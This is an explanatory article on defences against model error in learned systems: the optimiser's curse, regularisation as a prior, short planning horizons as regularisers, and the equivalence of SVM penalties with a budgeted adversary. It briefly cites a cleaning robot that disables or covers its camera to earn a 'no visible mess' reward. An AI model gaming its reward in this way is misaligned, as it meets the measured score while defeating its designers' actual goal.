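# Regularisation and risk-sensitive objectives as defences against model error in learned systems

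## Model error, and why optimisation makes it worse

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. Most contain a model, a mathematical description fitted to data that turns an input into a prediction, such as how far a robot will slide on a wet floor, which disease fits a set of symptoms, or which of two answers a user will prefer. The system then acts on the prediction. No finite dataset describes the world completely, so the model is always partly wrong. The difference between its predictions and the truth is its *model error*.

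Engineers have two long-standing defences against model error. *Regularisation* adds a penalty or constraint that pulls a fitted model, or a rule for choosing actions, away from the best-scoring solution and towards something simpler or already known. A *risk-sensitive objective* gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability under the model. Both defences give up some expected performance when the model is right in exchange for smaller losses when it is wrong, a trade-off called *conservatism*. Once a system searches for the best action, model error doesn't cancel out over many decisions as random noise would, which makes conservatism more worthwhile than it might otherwise seem.

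### A cleaning robot and its model

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates accidents in machine learning with a fictional robot that cleans an office, and the same example can be used to define the basic terms. The *state* of the office at any moment is where the robot and the messes are and how much charge the battery holds. The robot takes an *action*, such as mopping or driving to the next room, and the office moves to a new state, partly by chance. Mopping might remove a coffee stain nine times in ten and spread it the tenth time. These chances are called *transition probabilities*. Each step also brings a *reward*, a number that scores what happened, such as one point for a mess removed and minus fifty for a broken vase. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the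 next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. In modern systems it is often a neural network. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one run, for instance one evening's cleaning of T steps. The same policy brings different returns on different evenings, because chance plays a part, so designers usually look for the policy with the highest average. Thomas Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, writes this expected objective as

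$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \,\middle|\, s_0\right],$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, $s_t$ the state at step $t$, and $R$ the reward. The vast majority of work on planning and reinforcement learning (learning a policy from rewards) optimises this quantity or a close relative.

The robot has only estimates of the true transition probabilities, based on a limited number of evenings. It also lacks the true goal. The designer wants a clean office, but no sensor measures "clean", so the designer writes a score that counts the messes the camera detects. That score is a *proxy reward*, the quantity that training maximises in place of the true goal. The estimated probabilities and the proxy reward make up the *nominal model*, the single best guess that a system uses if it does not account for uncertainty in its estimates and reward.

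### Where the errors come from

The most familiar source of error is too little data. Suppose the robot has mopped a parquet floor four times without mishap. Its best estimate of the success rate is 100 per cent. But if the true rate is 80 per cent, four successes in a row will still happen about 41 per cent of the time. This kind of error shrinks as the robot gathers more data.

More data cannot fix a model that is unable to represent the truth. If the robot's model allows one slipping probability per room, but the real probability depends on whether the cleaners waxed the floor that week, extra data only gives a more precise estimate of an average that is wrong on any given day. A richer model could represent the effect of waxing, but it would need more data. Dietterich summarises learning theory with the rough rule that the error rate is proportional to model complexity divided by the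 amount of training data. A model of every aspect of the world would therefore need an impossible amount of data, and nobody could write down such a model anyway. Dietterich gives the example of listing the conditions for a car engine to start, which should include that there is no potato in the tail pipe.

A model can also fit its training data perfectly and fail because the world has changed. Amodei and colleagues point out that strategies learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. Sometimes the system causes the change itself, because a new policy takes the robot into rooms and situations that the old policy seldom reached and for which there is little data.

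*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that a wrong objective can lead to harmful behaviour "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". For example, a robot rewarded for an environment free of visible messes can disable its camera or cover the messes with something opaque. A third case, between a wrong objective and too little data, matters a good deal for language models. The designer could judge any single outcome correctly, but judgement is expensive, so the system extrapolates from a small sample of judgements. The reward is then itself a learned model and has errors like any other.

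### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the model's estimates are unbiased, meaning that its estimate for any given plan is right on average. A plan picked at random will then perform as well as its estimate on average, but a plan picked because its estimate is the highest will perform worse on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their main examples along with a short proof. Auction theorists call a closely related effect the winner's curse, and much of the recent literature uses that name for both.

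The cleanest example has n options whose true values are all exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one, and each estimate carries an independent error from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst takes the option with the highest estimate. Its true value is zero, as it must be. Its estimated value is the largest of n random draws. That largest draw falls below x only if all n draws do, which has probability $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a single draw falls below x. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging over it gives the formula that *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) sets out in more general form:

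$$\kappa_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

with $\varphi$ the bell curve itself. For n = 1 the integral is zero: no choice, no curse. For n = 3 it is 0.85, for n = 10 it is 1.54, and for n = 100 it is 2.51. These figures are in units of the standard deviation of the estimates. If estimates are typically off by ten points, the winner among a hundred worthless options will look worth about 25.

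So a larger search widens the gap at a diminishing rate, though with normal errors the gap never levels off. Going from ten options to a hundred adds a little less than one standard deviation. A common shortcut puts the gap for $n$ options at $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, but Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, warn that this holds only for large $n$; for four options it gives 1.67, when the correct value is 1.03. A stronger optimiser has much the same effect as a longer list of options, because a planner that searches a whole space of policies in effect compares far more candidates than an analyst with a spreadsheet.

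The number of candidates exaggerates the problem, however, because their errors are rarely independent. Suppose an analyst is equally likely to overrate or underrate each of two equally good options by one unit. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the option with the higher estimate looks half a unit too good on average. If both errors always go the same way, the chosen option's estimate is right on average. Similarly, when two cleaning routes depend on the same misjudged lift, the mistake shifts both estimates together, so choosing between them adds no bias from that mistake.

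The optimiser's curse is worst when all the options have equal true values. When one option is better, the analyst tends to pick it because its true value is higher. Smith and Winkler calculated the effect for three options with evenly spaced true values, but their first published figures were wrong. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to their simulation and reported that the curse shrinks much more slowly with spacing than they had first stated.

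| Spacing of true values (in standard deviations of the estimates) | Average overstatement, first printed | Average overstatement, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

When the options are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the right one nearly three times in four, but should still expect its value to fall short of the estimate by about half a standard deviation.

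None of this depends on the bell curve, because the proof in Ben-Haim needs only unbiased estimates. Suppose c is the chosen option and b is the truly best one. The overstatement of c is its estimate minus its true value. Since b has a true value at least as large as c's and an estimate no larger than c's, the overstatement of c is at least as large as the estimation error of b. That error averages zero because b is fixed in advance, so the average overstatement of c is zero or more.

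### How much of the winner's lead is real

In practice options differ in true value *and* the estimates contain errors, and it would be useful to know how the winner's apparent lead divides between the two. Hu and Tang give the answer for the case where both are normally distributed. Let s be the standard deviation of the true values and e that of the errors that differ from option to option. The winner's estimate then lies on average $\kappa_n\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$ above the mean of the options. A share $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of that lead is real and the remainder is luck, so

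$$\text{overstatement} = \kappa_n\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

With s = 0, this reduces to the example of worthless options. With s = e, half the winner's lead is real. A larger n raises the real and lucky parts of the lead in the same proportion, so in this simple setting searching harder never makes the chosen option worse, but the estimate overstates that option's value by a growing amount.

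Actual harm requires a further condition, such as a pool of candidates that are mostly worse than what the system already has. If all candidates are equally bad and the estimates are noisy, a system that adopts whatever scores higher will sometimes adopt bad changes and record each one as a gain. Hu and Tang prove that true performance then drifts downwards, provided that each round uses fresh test items. Harm can also arise when error grows where the search ends up. Dietterich notes that an optimum often sits on the boundary of what the constraints allow, "precisely where the model is most likely to be incorrect". For example, a cleaning schedule that uses every minute of battery life is the best on paper, but overestimating the battery life by two minutes would ruin it.

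Hu and Tang measured the curse in language models that improve their own instructions. In each round, a model from Alibaba's open Qwen family wrote four rewrites of its current instruction, scored them on a small set of selection items, and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 items not used for selection by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. After the first round, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites, depending on the setting, were real improvements. True performance drifted downward in exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones, so the study firmly supports the finding that scores were inflated, but not that performance got worse. Using more selection items reliably reduced the inflation, while stricter rules for accepting a change did not beat the simple keep-if-better rule over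 whole runs.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, argue that more or better data does not always cure the problem. They looked at 55 articles in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, and found that all but two had used a predictive model to estimate what the new policy would have achieved. The usual reassurances are that the model is accurate and well calibrated, that the historical data came from random assignment, that the model class is rich enough to contain the truth, and that the analysts used one half of the data to choose the policy and the other half to judge it. Splitting the data deals with pure noise, because the luck that favoured an option in one half won't repeat in the other, but it doesn't correct an error that both halves share.

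They demonstrate this with the problem of assigning refugees to cities to raise employment. They built synthetic data that closely resembled the real case, except that no assignment could do better than a random one. Applying a published method to these data still gave estimated gains of around 60 per cent, within the range of 22 to 75 per cent published for the real problem. A large and stable predicted gain is therefore compatible with no gain at all. This doesn't show that the real gains were illusory, and one of the teams behind the published estimates has since produced new ones that avoid the predictive model, to establish its gains properly.

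One of the shared errors in their analysis comes from regularisation itself, because a penalty pulls estimates towards zero where data are scarce. The resulting bias is small on the historical data, which contain few such cases. But a new policy may send many people into those cases, and an assignment that is harmful but rarely recorded will look roughly neutral. Bastani and colleagues construct an example with a penalised linear model in which the false gain can be made arbitrarily large. Smith and Winkler had recommended shrinking each estimate towards a prior expectation as the remedy for the curse, so the value that estimates are pulled towards evidently matters, and zero is safe only if it is a cautious guess.

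### Known and unknown unknowns

Dietterich sorts the available responses by whether the system can reason about the error. *Known unknowns* are uncertain aspects of the world that the model represents, such as a probability of slipping known only to lie between 5 and 20 per cent, and *unknown unknowns* are aspects that the model leaves out. Any of the sources of error described above can produce either kind. A waxed floor is an unknown unknown for a robot whose model leaves out wax, but it becomes a known unknown once the designer allows for a range of slipperiness.

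He lists four responses to known unknowns. Robust optimisation looks for the decision with the best worst-case result over an *uncertainty set* of parameter values that the designer treats as possible. Regularisation penalises complexity in the fitted model. Risk-sensitive objectives replace the expected return with a measure that emphasises bad outcomes, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes. Robust inference carries uncertainty about the model's parameters through every calculation, either by treating them as random quantities or by computing with whole sets of probability distributions. Because regularisation and risk-sensitive objectives are both responses to known unknowns, they can be expected to protect only against errors that somebody has in some form allowed for.

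A case from Dietterich's own laboratory lies outside that limit. His group trained a vision system to recognise 54 groups of freshwater insects, and it did well on test images. Real samples from streams also contain leaves, twigs and other species. The classifier had to assign every image to one of its 54 groups, so it labelled every leaf as an insect. A heavier penalty on its weights would not have added a category for leaves. The group tried rejecting images on which the classifier had low confidence. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, this rule rejected more than 20 per cent of the known insects and accepted more than 20 per cent of the foreign objects.

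Dietterich proposes four separate approaches for unknown unknowns: detecting that the model has failed before acting on it; using causal models, which carry over to new conditions better than correlations do; combining different methods in a portfolio, so that one can succeed where another fails; and enlarging the model. He calls his catalogue incomplete, and each addition to a model may introduce a new error.

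### An opponent with a budget

The four responses to known unknowns can all be understood by imagining an *adversary* who sees the system's plan and then changes the model in whatever way hurts that plan most. The designer picks the plan that performs best after the adversary's changes. The adversary is a device for finding the errors on which a plan depends, and using it doesn't assume that the robot's office is actually hostile. It works directly against the optimiser's curse, since an option that looks good only because of a favourable error is the easiest to spoil.

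Dietterich writes that letting the adversary set every uncertain quantity to its worst value at once "often results in very poor solutions", because the adversary can then create a devastating worst case against any plan. A *budget* addresses this by limiting the total change. If $\delta_i$ is the size of the change to the i-th parameter, the adversary must keep $\sum_i \delta_i \le B$. It can then do serious damage in one place or slight damage in many, but not serious damage everywhere.

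An invented example shows the effect. The robot has a tight cleaning plan that scores 30 points under the nominal model but loses 3 points for every minute of unforeseen delay, because each job waits on the one before. A looser plan scores 24 points and loses 1 point a minute. Staying on the charging dock scores zero regardless of delay. The adversary's budget is the total number of minutes of delay it can add. If the budget is below 3 minutes, the tight plan is still the better choice. At 5 minutes the tight plan scores 15 points and the looser plan 19, so a designer who takes delays of that size seriously will choose the looser plan, even though it scores 6 points less on an ordinary evening. Above 24 minutes, or with no limit on the adversary, both plans score below zero in the worst case and the best response is to leave the robot on its dock.

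The right budget for the adversary depends on how wrong the model is likely to be, and the adversarial method does not estimate that. Dietterich suggests solving the problem for a range of budgets and plotting performance against robustness, so that the designer can at least see how much performance each further minute of protection would sacrifice before choosing a budget.

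## What regularisation does to a learned model

Regularisation, too, has a strength that somebody must choose. Suppose the cleaning robot predicts how many minutes a room will take from thirty features, such as the floor area, the number of desks and the day of the week, and has records of forty cleanings to learn from. Training searches a family of functions for the one, h, whose predictions $h(x_i)$ lie closest to the recorded times $y_i$. A *loss* L scores each miss, for instance by its square. Regularised training adds a price for complexity and minimises

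$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(h(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \lVert h \rVert,$$

where $\lVert h \rVert$ measures the complexity of h, often as the sum of its squared weights, and λ (zero or more) sets the price.

At λ = 0, only the fit counts. A model with thirty weights can fit most of the variation in forty cleanings, including chance variation, so after one slow Tuesday it predicts slow cleanings every Tuesday. Such a model *overfits*, meaning that it matches its records closely but predicts new cleanings badly. As λ grows, a weight stays large only if it improves the fit substantially. In the limit, as Dietterich notes, every weight is zero, and the model gives the same answer for every room.

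### Exchanging variance for bias

If we fitted the model many times, each time to a different set of forty cleanings, its predictions would vary. The *variance* of a prediction measures how much it scatters from one set to the next, and its *bias* is the difference between its average and the truth. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, plus the randomness in cleaning times that no model could predict. A penalty lowers the variance because chance patterns in the records can no longer move the weights as far. It also adds bias because it shrinks the model's estimates of real effects as well as spurious ones.

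Shrinking an unbiased estimate by a small fraction ε cuts its variance by a fraction of roughly 2ε, while the squared bias grows only with ε². Some penalty therefore helps almost any noisy estimate, but it is hard to know how much to apply. Designers usually fit the model at several values of the penalty weight λ and keep the one with the lowest error on *validation data*, records they held back from training. If records are scarce, they use cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the validation set.

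### A penalty as a prior belief

A penalty on squared weights has the same effect as a belief, held before seeing any data, that the weights are probably close to zero. The simplest case has a single unknown quantity θ. Suppose that θ comes from a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ² (the *prior*), and that an analyst has an estimate x of it with noise variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the most probable value of θ is the one that minimises

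$$\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{(\theta-m)^2}{\tau^2}.$$

The left-hand term is a loss and the right-hand term a penalty for straying from m. Multiplying through by σ² shows that λ equals σ²/τ², so noisy data or a confident prior call for a heavier penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\theta = m + w\,(x-m), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The shrinkage weight w is the share of the estimate's distance from m that survives.

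Suppose the values of two options have prior mean 5 and prior variance 4. Option A has an estimate of 10 with noise variance 1, so w = 4/5 and the estimate shrinks to 9. Option B has a higher estimate, 12, but its noise variance is 25, so w = 4/29 and the estimate shrinks to about 6. Shrinkage reverses the ranking, and under these assumptions B has only about a 7 per cent chance of being the better option. If the prior is right, shrinkage also corrects the optimiser's curse, because each shrunken estimate is the average true value of options with the same raw estimate and noise variance. An analyst who picks the option with the highest shrunken estimate will therefore not be disappointed on average.

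The ranking reverses because the two options get different penalties, with λ = 0.25 for option A and λ = 6.25 for option B. A single λ would have shrunk both leads over 5 by the same factor and left B in front. Ordinary penalised training avoids part of this problem because its loss is a sum over records, so averages based on more records shrink less. The average of n equally noisy records keeps a share n/(n + λ) of its distance from the prior mean. With λ = 1, an average of four records keeps 80 per cent of that distance and an average of a hundred keeps 99 per cent.

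The prior can also be wrong. If the true value is at distance $d$ from the prior mean, the expected squared error of B's shrunken estimate is $25w^2 + (1-w)^2d^2$. This is about 3.4 if the true value is 7 and about 75 if it is 15, compared with 25 without shrinkage. The break-even distance is 5.7, nearly three prior standard deviations, so the penalty still reduces expected error when the prior is moderately wrong but can greatly increase it when the prior is badly wrong.

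Transition probabilities work the same way. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the robot's four flawless moppings of the parquet floor lowers its estimated success rate from 100 per cent to five in six, or 83 per cent. The new estimate is a weighted average of the observed rate and a prior of 50 per cent, with a third of the weight on the prior. In *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) show that expected squared error is lowest when the weight on a uniform prior is K/(K + n), where n is the number of observations and K depends on the true probabilities. For a true success rate of 80 per cent, K is 1.8, so the best weight is 31 per cent after four attempts and under 2 per cent after a hundred. In practice nobody knows the true rate, so the designer has to put an estimate into the formula.

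### Planning with a shorter horizon

Planning can also be regularised without an explicit penalty, by lowering the discount factor. Many MDPs have no fixed last step, so the planner multiplies a reward t steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as a rough *planning horizon* of 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 2 steps for γ = 0.5. A shorter horizon saves computing time. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that it can also improve performance when the model comes from limited data, even if computing time is unlimited.

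The analysis uses two discount factors. One defines the problem and measures how good a policy really is. The other is used for planning, and the designer may set it lower. The *planning loss* is the true value lost, from the worst starting state, by following the policy that looks best in the estimated model instead of the truly best policy.

In their explanation, the horizon acts as a limit on complexity. At γ = 0 the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so if the rewards are known and there are no ties, only one policy can result, whatever the transition data. As γ rises, the number of policies that some set of transition probabilities could make optimal never falls. It eventually reaches at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ for |S| states and |A| actions, except in the trivial case where every state offers the same best reward. With ten states and two actions, that is at least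 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more policies the planner could choose, the more room there is for noise in the data to affect its choice.

The resulting bound is easiest to read in terms of horizons. Let H be the true horizon, h the planning horizon, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and n the number of observations of each action in each state. With high probability,

$$\text{planning loss} \le R_{\max}\left[(H-h) + 2h^2\sqrt{\frac{C_h}{2n}}\,\right],$$

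where $C_h$ grows with the logarithm of the number of states, actions and possible policies. The cost of short sight, H − h, falls by one for every step added to the horizon. The cost of relying on a wrong model rises with the square of the horizon or faster, because errors in the transition probabilities compound. More data shrink the second cost and leave the first alone, so the best horizon lengthens as data accumulate.

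The bound is too loose to be a useful numerical guarantee. With H = 100 and h = 2, it allows a loss of 98 times the largest reward from the short horizon alone, while no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call the earlier bounds loose because those bounds ignore the structure of the problem. Their own bound depends on how strongly actions influence the next state and how much the states differ in value. If the robot's actions hardly affect where it ends up, it loses almost no reward by planning over a short horizon.

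The experiment is more persuasive than the bound. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. From each MDP they drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 runs of ten random actions. They estimated a model by counting transitions, planned in it with eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured the resulting policies in the true MDP. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, on average and in almost every MDP, but its average stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65. Those averages correspond to looking fewer than three steps ahead in a problem with a horizon of 100, even with about 25 observations of each action in each state.

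These random problems probably make short horizons look better than they usually are. Each action can lead to any of five of the ten states, so few long routes are worth planning. But the same pattern appeared on a benchmark in which a robot collects rocks. The planner there was a tree search, which samples possible futures from an accurate simulator. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sampled futures, an intermediate search depth always produced the highest reward, and that depth increased with the number of samples. The error in this test came from limited sampling rather than limited records.

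The designer still has to find the right horizon without access to the true MDP. Jiang and colleagues found that cross-validation came close to the best fixed discount factor at every data size they tried. They warn that it is less reliable here than in ordinary prediction, because a policy's value depends non-linearly on the estimated probabilities, so unbiased estimates of the probabilities still give a biased estimate of the value. Rathnam and colleagues add that datasets small enough to need regularisation are often too small to split.

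### Which prior a short horizon implies

Rathnam and colleagues later proved that planning with a lower discount factor gives the same policy as keeping the true discount factor and mixing every estimated transition distribution with one common distribution. The common distribution has weight $(\gamma-\gamma_p)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the true discount factor and $\gamma_p$ is the planning discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma_p = 0.5$, the robot plans as though about half of its steps will take it somewhere unrelated to what it just did. The two policies match because the common part adds the same constant to the value of every action, so it cannot affect which action is best, and what remains is the original model with a smaller discount factor.

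This prior is odd because it has the same weight for an action tried twice as for one tried two hundred times, whereas a prior's weight should fall as observations accumulate. At $\gamma_p$ = 0.5, it is equivalent to adding about 196 imaginary observations for the familiar action and about two for the unfamiliar one. A short horizon thus resembles the single λ that failed to reverse the ranking of options A and B. In tests on uneven data, a uniform prior of fixed strength generally gave lower losses than a shorter horizon in the random MDPs and in River Swim, a standard six-state problem in which the large reward lies upstream. The two methods performed about equally in a third problem, a small grid.

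In River Swim, using either the short horizon or the uniform prior amounts to assuming, wrongly, that swimming left and swimming right lead to similar places. A prior under which each action moves the swimmer in its own direction lowered the loss. Rathnam and colleagues use the same example to point out that a more accurate model can produce a worse policy. Overestimating the chance of moving upstream leaves the best policy unchanged, while a smaller underestimate can make the swimmer give up on the large reward.

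Lowering the discount factor can also be exactly equivalent to adding a penalty. This holds for methods that learn state values directly from experience, without a model of the transitions, by repeatedly adjusting each state's value towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) proved that, for these methods, lowering the discount factor from γ to $\gamma_p$ is the same as keeping γ, rescaling the rewards and the learning rate, and adding a penalty on squared value estimates with weight $\lambda = (\gamma-\gamma_p)/(2\gamma_p)$. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 gives λ = 0.05, and going to 0.5 gives λ = 0.49. The penalty applies to each state in proportion to how often it occurs in the data, so rarely visited states get the least regularisation. Rathnam and colleagues later found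 the same defect through a different analysis.

In tests on 1,000 small grid worlds, Amit and colleagues found that lowering the discount factor improved value estimates most when there was little data, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the system moved slowly from one part of the grid to another. An ordinary penalty on squared weights did about as well. On simulated robots, the best discount factor was about 0.99 with 200,000 steps of experience, the largest amount tested, and generally lower with fewer steps. Results varied widely between robots, and neither method was consistently better.

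*POMRL* (2022) reports that a correct prior on the transition probabilities lengthens the best horizon, just as extra data do, which suggests that a prior and a shorter horizon partly substitute for each other as regularisers. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that systems learning from a fixed dataset need a lower discount factor when the data are small or patchy, and that lowering it also works as a form of pessimism about the model. It is pessimistic because discounting is equivalent to a chance at each step that the run ends with no further reward, which is the worst possible outcome if rewards are never negative.

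A shorter horizon is not always better. Lefebvre and Durand trained policies to balance a pole on a moving cart, with five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise. With clean readings, the longest horizon gave the highest return. With mild noise a shorter one could do better, and with heavy noise no discount factor worked. In *HaM-World* (2026), a planner with a learned neural model did best at intermediate horizons, between 6 and 14 steps, on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, its return on three of the tasks was 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at its normal setting. Some of that drop may come from the search rather than the model, since the planner had the same number of samples to cover longer sequences of actions.

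### Large networks with little explicit penalty

Dietterich wrote in 2017 that virtually all applications of machine learning use some form of regularisation. Many large neural networks have enough weights to fit their training data exactly, yet still predict well on new data with little or no explicit penalty. This is partly due to *implicit regularisation*, a tendency of the training procedure to produce simple solutions.

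Suppose a model with two weights predicts $w_1 + w_2$, and its only training record has the answer 2. The weights (1, 1) fit perfectly, and so do (10, −8). Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Starting from zero, it changes both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares. The minimum of the penalised objective also approaches this point as λ approaches zero. The same holds for any linear model trained on squared loss from zero. From another starting point, gradient descent reaches the perfect fit nearest to that point, so starting from an already trained model acts like a prior centred on that model. Stopping early keeps the weights even closer to their starting values, much as a larger λ would.

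Implicit regularisation also accounts for *double descent*, in which the error on new data falls, rises and falls again as a model gains weights. For linear models with independent, normally distributed inputs the effect of noise has an exact formula. With 100 training records and noise variance 1, it adds this much to the expected squared error:

| Number of weights | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
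|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error added by noise | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With about 100 weights, the model has almost only one way to fit the records exactly, and that fit must swing sharply to pass through the noise. With 1,000 weights, infinitely many fits are exact, and gradient descent finds a smooth one. A well-chosen explicit penalty removes the peak in test error near 100 weights.

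The low figure on the right comes with a large bias. If the true effects are spread evenly over 1,000 weights, the smallest perfect fit to 100 records recovers on average only a tenth of their squared size. A very large model therefore predicts well only if most of the true effect lies in the few directions that the data cover. Deep networks are not linear, and no comparably exact formula describes which of their many perfect fits training will reach. They still have an implicit prior, but nobody chose it or can write it down, so it is hard to predict where it will be wrong.

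### Errors that a penalty leaves in place

There is strong evidence that regularisation reduces model error caused by limited data, but this evidence does not extend to errors in the objective. These planning experiments measured success by the same reward that the planner pursued, apart from some noise in the estimates, so they cannot show what happens when the reward is a poor proxy. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess gains from covering its camera at the next step, so even heavy discounting of future rewards leaves that action attractive. Penalties that keep a policy close to a trusted earlier one limit how far a wrong reward can change it, but they do not correct the reward.

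A change in the world after training is a different problem because, as Dietterich points out, learning theory gives guarantees only when the cases a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Validation data usually come from the old world too, so they select a λ that suits the old office and can't be used to detect errors in the factory. The prior's influence also fades as records accumulate. After ten thousand cleanings in one office, a fixed λ hardly affects the robot's estimates, however wrong they may be on a factory floor. For certain models, though, a penalty on the weights protects against an exact set of changes to the inputs, which can be worked out from the penalty's equivalence with an adversary.

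## When a penalty is equivalent to planning for an adversary

*Robust optimisation* gives the imagined adversary a mathematical form. Let θ stand for what the designer chooses, such as a set of weights or a policy, u for the quantities that might be wrong, and U for the uncertainty set. The designer then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{u\in U}\ L(\theta,u),$$

where L is the loss. The inner maximum is the adversary's best response to θ, and computing it afresh for every candidate θ can be slow. For some models, though, the inner maximum has an exact formula, which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty.

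### The worst case for a linear classifier

Suppose the cleaning robot has to decide whether an object on the floor is rubbish (label y = +1) or something to leave alone (y = −1). It measures two features of the object, x = (x₁, x₂). A *linear classifier* computes the score $w\cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and labels the object as rubbish if the score is positive. The *margin* of a recorded example is its label times its score, so a positive margin means a correct answer. A *support vector machine* (SVM), a standard classifier, trains on the *hinge loss* max(0, 1 − margin). This loss is zero if the margin is at least 1, and otherwise equals the amount by which the margin falls short of 1.

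If the adversary shifts the features by δ, the score changes by $w\cdot\delta$. For a given length of shift, the change is largest when δ is parallel to w, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. A shift of length d therefore changes the score by at most $d\lVert w\rVert$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. For weights (3, 4) this norm is 5, so a shift of length 0.2 can change the score by up to 1.0.

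How much the adversary's shift raises the hinge loss depends on the example's original margin. For an example with margin 0.5, the loss rises from 0.5 to 1.5, an increase of $d\lVert w\rVert$. An example with margin 1.2 starts with no loss. The same shift lowers its margin to 0.2, but its loss rises only to 0.8, because the hinge loss stays at zero until the margin falls below 1. The worst-case loss therefore equals the original loss plus a norm penalty for examples that already incur a loss, and is smaller than that sum for examples with margins above 1.

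Measuring the shift differently leads to a different penalty:

| Limit on the shift | Worst shift for weights (3, 4) | Change in score | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at most 0.2 | (0.12, 0.16) | 1.0 | 0.2 × root of the sum of squared weights |
| Each feature changes by at most 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 1.4 | 0.2 × sum of absolute weights |
| Absolute changes add up to at most 0.2 | (0, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 × largest absolute weight |

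In each row, the penalty uses the *dual* of the norm that limits the shift. Choosing a penalty therefore amounts to assuming a particular kind of measurement error.

### One budget for all the training examples

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, extended the argument from one example to a whole training set. Their adversary may shift every input $x_i$ by its own $\delta_i$, but the lengths of the shifts must add up to no more than c. If no linear classifier can separate the two classes in the training data perfectly, then

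$$\max_{\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le c}\ \sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big) = c\lVert w\rVert + \sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)$$

for every choice of w and b. The left side has an adversary and no penalty, the right side has a penalty and no adversary, and the same classifier minimises both.

The proof uses the fact that the data are not separable, so every classifier gets at least one example wrong, and that example already incurs a loss. If the adversary uses its whole budget $c$ on that example, the total loss rises by $c\lVert w\rVert$. Spreading the budget over several examples cannot raise the loss further, because an example that receives a share $d_i$ adds at most $d_i\lVert w\rVert$, and the shares add up to $c$.

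With separable data, the penalised objective and the worst-case loss can differ. Suppose there are two examples with a single feature, one at x = 1 labelled +1 and one at x = −1 labelled −1, a classifier with score wx, and a budget of 0.2. Any weight of 1.25 or more keeps both margins at 1 or above whatever the adversary does, so its worst-case loss is zero. The penalised objective instead selects w = 1, where its value is 0.2. Xu and colleagues point out that the penalised loss is still an upper bound on the worst case for separable data, so the mismatch is on the cautious side. The mismatch is common, however, because an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, which draws curved boundaries by comparing how close inputs are to each other, can separate any training set without contradictory records.

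Earlier robust classifiers gave each example its own budget. With forty examples and a budget of 0.2 each, the total is 8, and the equivalent penalty can be up to forty times as heavy as with a shared budget of 0.2. Xu and colleagues consider this overly conservative because it assumes that all the measurements go wrong in the most harmful way at once. They use this conservatism to explain an earlier finding that ordinary penalised SVMs often outperform such classifiers when the noise is not adversarial.

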